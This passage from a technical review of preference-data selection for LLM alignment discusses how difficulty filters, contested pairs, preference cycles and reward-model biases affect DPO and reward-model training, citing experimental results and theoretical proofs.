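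Some of the advantage may come from tuning, since the researchers optimised the cut-offs. With Qwen3-8B-Base, a method that generates new pairs from the model itself scored higher on AlpacaEval, at 74.1%.

The discarded pairs were less useful for training than the pairs the filter kept, but they still had some value. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base on the discarded pairs alone, using two different losses, and compared the results with the starting models on three benchmarks. The trained models won more than half the time in 11 of the 12 tests, with win rates of up to 64%.

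### Pairs that are too hard for a small model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some pairs are too difficult for a given model. They trained models on half of a dataset, measured the DPO loss on the other half, and swapped the halves. A high loss on a pair means the model cannot predict its label from what it learned from the other half.

Dropping the hardest 40% to 50% of pairs helped all four models tested. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate rose from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B. This result conflicts with Qi and colleagues' success in training on low-margin pairs.

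The best cut-off depended on model size. In a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did best when trained on the easiest 64%, and a 14-billion-parameter one on the easiest 81%. These estimates come from the peaks of curves fitted to noisy results, but they suggest that roughly a sixth of the dataset harmed the small model and helped the large one.

However, Gao and colleagues found that different models learned the pairs in much the same order. Difficulty may therefore be largely a property of the pair, even if models differ in how much difficulty they can handle. If so, a dataset's publisher could include a difficulty score with each pair and let developers choose their own cut-offs. Still, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking of the pairs than with its own.

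Mislabelled pairs would also look difficult, so label errors could explain the decline. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. The decline still occurred, and they conclude that label errors are not the main cause. But if half of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave half wrong, so the test cannot rule out labels that are close to random.

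### What contested pairs record

A model may also fail to predict a label because people want different things, as they often did in the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined in *Diverging Preferences*. The original public release of one dataset, HelpSteer2, omits the pairs with high disagreement, reducing it from about 12,000 pairs to 10,000.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a 50-word answer about a necklace and 40% prefer a 350-word one. If a developer deletes pairs with split votes like this, the model learns answer length only from the remaining pairs. If the developer records only the majority's choice, the preference for the short answer looks unanimous. Keeping every vote gives the correct Bradley-Terry margin, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

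Even then, the trained policy may serve only the majority. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the odds of the short answer by 1.5 to the power 1/β. With a β of 0.1, that factor is about 58, so a policy that started at even odds would write the short answer 98% of the time. With a β of 1, it would do so 60% of the time. Keeping the votes preserves the information, but the developer still has to decide how the model should use it.

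Automated judging also hides disagreement among annotators. In one of the two datasets, a language-model judge picked a winner in 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed on which response was better and in 73.8% of pairs where they disagreed. In the other dataset, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%.

The researchers also tested whether a small margin identifies contested pairs. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. A filter that deletes small-margin pairs may therefore keep many contested pairs, each labeled with one side's choice.

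Reward models that predict a range of opinions did somewhat better. One version, which gives each response a mean reward and a variance, scored 0.62 and 0.58 at finding contested pairs in the two datasets. It predicted which response annotators preferred as accurately as a standard reward model did. It still can't reliably identify disagreement from one label per pair.

Treating contested pairs as ties also loses information. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Annotators then split evenly on every pair, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. But if annotators rank all three responses, B never comes first in the divided population, while it comes first a third of the time in the indifferent one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise labels alone cannot reveal the mixture of preferences in a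 population, and that rankings of at least three responses are needed. Knowing which labels came from the same person would also help.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose filtering people instead of pairs. Chatbot users sometimes see two responses and pick one, but some of them click at random. Cai and Li take the two responses from different models, A and B, and assume that a user picks A with probability

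$$\tfrac12+\eta\,(\mu-\tfrac12)$$

where μ is the rate at which attentive users prefer A and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks A 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%. The method estimates η from each user's history and keeps the labels of attentive users, including their labels on close or contested pairs.

Filtering can still remove a minority's views. A careful user who likes model B's style may pick model A's response only half the time, which looks the same as clicking at random. The simplest version of the method assumes that μ is the same for everyone. Cai and Li suggest grouping users where that assumption fails.

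### When no single reward fits

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data covers every relevant difference, the choice of pairs affects how quickly the model learns the reward, but not which reward it learns from unlimited labels. But Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that when no reward fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons.

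They give an example with three people, each of whom has a consistent ranking:

- The first ranks the responses C, A, B.
- The second ranks them B, C, A.
- The third ranks them A, B, C.

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The pooled preferences form a cycle, which no set of rewards can reproduce. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point and concludes that the Bradley-Terry assumption would then hold only for labels from a single person.

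Munos and colleagues show that the fitted reward r must give every response y the correct average win rate against the sampled responses:

$$\sum_z \mu(z)\,P(y\succ z)=\sum_z \mu(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

Here μ(z) is the probability of sampling response z, and P is the true preference probability. The fit can be wrong on individual pairs as long as the errors average out. If a developer samples one response more often, the errors no longer average out and the rewards have to change.

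Solving this equation for the cycle gives the following rewards. In the last three rows, the developer samples one response 60% of the time and each of the others 20%.

| Most sampled response | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal sampling) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |
| C | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |

Each response can come out on top, although nobody's preferences have changed. The winner is whichever response beats the one that appears most often.

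Deleting pairs can reverse the preference that a reward model learns. Suppose a filter removes every comparison between A and B, and the remaining labels favour B over C and C over A, each by two to one. A reward model can fit both ratios exactly, but it then predicts that B beats A 80% of the time, although two-thirds of people prefer A to B. The training loss doesn't reveal the error because it covers only the remaining pairs.

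Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training minimises the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the fitted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. More labels bring the model closer to this weighted best fit rather than to the true preferences. In a simulation with over 131,000 labels, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the Bradley-Terry model and 6.6 points when it did not.

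Choosing pairs before labelling, based only on the responses, changes the weights on the pairs. Filtering them afterwards, based on the labels, can also change the preference probabilities in the data. For example, suppose annotators prefer one kind of response 60% of the time, and a filter keeps 90% of the labels that agree with this majority but only 30% of the others. Of 100 labels, 54 majority labels and 12 minority labels remain, so annotators now appear to prefer that kind of response 82% of the time. Such a filter can distort the learned reward even if the original labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

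Pukdee and colleagues also show that a Bradley-Terry reward always fits if the chosen and rejected responses for each prompt come from two independent sources. Pairs made by editing a rejected response into the chosen one don't meet this condition. A reward may still fit them, but Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence between the two responses as a warning sign.

To test whether wide margins are enough, they also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and evaluated them on UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP had the smallest margins but reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for Anthropic-HH and 74.8% for a safety dataset. SHP's comparisons covered more of the differences that mattered in the test. A filter that increases margins by removing whole kinds of comparison could therefore make a reward model less accurate. UltraFeedback's own training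 data, which had wide margins and fairly good coverage, gave the best result, 82.2%.

### How common the problem is

Sampling can matter even when preferences do not form a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. A is the best response, but B has a much higher average win rate if most of the sampled responses are as bad as C.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this effect in the IPO loss. They prove that sampling cannot change the ranking if preferences are strongly transitive. Preferences are strongly transitive if people who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C, at least as strongly as they prefer A to B or B to C. Bradley-Terry preferences always meet this condition.

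Cycles can also destabilise repeated training on a model's own responses. The policy moves towards a response that beats the one it currently makes most likely, and then towards another that beats the new one. Chen and colleagues show that the policy can keep oscillating like this. Adding responses from a fixed source, or keeping the policy closer to a fixed reference policy, can stop the oscillation.

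Their experiments give little reason to think that cycles are common. They built preferences among four responses from the HelpSteer dataset by comparing each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness. This method makes cycles more likely, but they found only 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Because the preferences came from ratings of separate qualities rather than people's overall choices, these counts don't show how often cycles occur in ordinary preference data.

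One solution is to drop the single reward. Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. With unlimited data, its prediction for a pair does not depend on how often that pair appears. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the three-way cycle, this policy produces each response a third of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) connects this approach to maximal lotteries, a voting method that assigns each option a probability instead of choosing a single winner.

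On a summarisation task, the best model trained this way beat a conventional one in 59.8% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues warn that this is not a fair test of the two approaches, because one used a preference model and the other a separately trained reward model. A preference model still needs examples of every kind of comparison, so it cannot recover a kind that a filter has removed entirely.

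### Biases passed on by the filter

A filter based on a reward model tends to keep pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly. This can introduce a bias even if every label is right. Suppose the better response is longer in 500 pairs and shorter in another 500, and a reward model that favours length ranks 90% of the first group correctly but only 50% of the second. Keeping only the correctly ranked pairs leaves 450 from the first group and 250 from the second. The better response is now longer in 64% of the pairs, up from 50% before filtering.

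Gao and colleagues saw a possible case of this. Their filter tended to make models write longer responses, which they attribute to a bias in the data. Mistral-7B's raw win rate rose by 16.4 points, and its length-adjusted win rate rose by 12.0 points.

Judges can also pass on preferences about content. In contested pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. In another test, a judge gave responses that answered several readings of an unclear prompt 8.5 out of 10 on average, and those that asked for clarification 6.9. A filter built on such a judge could remove examples of a model refusing or asking for clarification, and a model trained on the filtered data would then score higher on a benchmark that uses a similar judge.

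To detect this, a developer can set aside a random sample of pairs before filtering, have people label them, and measure the trained model's accuracy on each kind of pair. A sample of 1,000 gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for overall accuracy. But if only 50 of those pairs involve refusals, the standard error for refusals is about 6.5 points, so rare kinds of pair need a larger sample.

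Combining several scorers can reduce errors that they don't share. In the influence experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that selecting pairs with both low-compute scores gave better models than using either score alone. Even when they reversed 10% to 40% of the validation labels at random, the selected pairs often gave better results than the full dataset. Unlike random errors, which partly cancel out, a bias toward longer responses that all the scorers share would remain.

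A developer can keep a contested or evenly matched pair by labeling it a tie. The model then learns that the margin between the two responses should be small, but the label does not show whether people are indifferent or divided. MixDPO instead trains on close pairs with a different loss.

Weighting can preserve the original balance of comparisons. For example, a developer could keep a random tenth of the pairs that a filter would delete and count each one ten times. On average, this restores the frequency of every kind of pair, and the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues implies that the best-fitting reward would be the same as for the unfiltered data. But the large weights make individual training runs less predictable, and they restore wrong labels along with right ones. The method therefore works better for pairs that a filter rejects as uninformative than for pairs whose labels are probably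 wrong.
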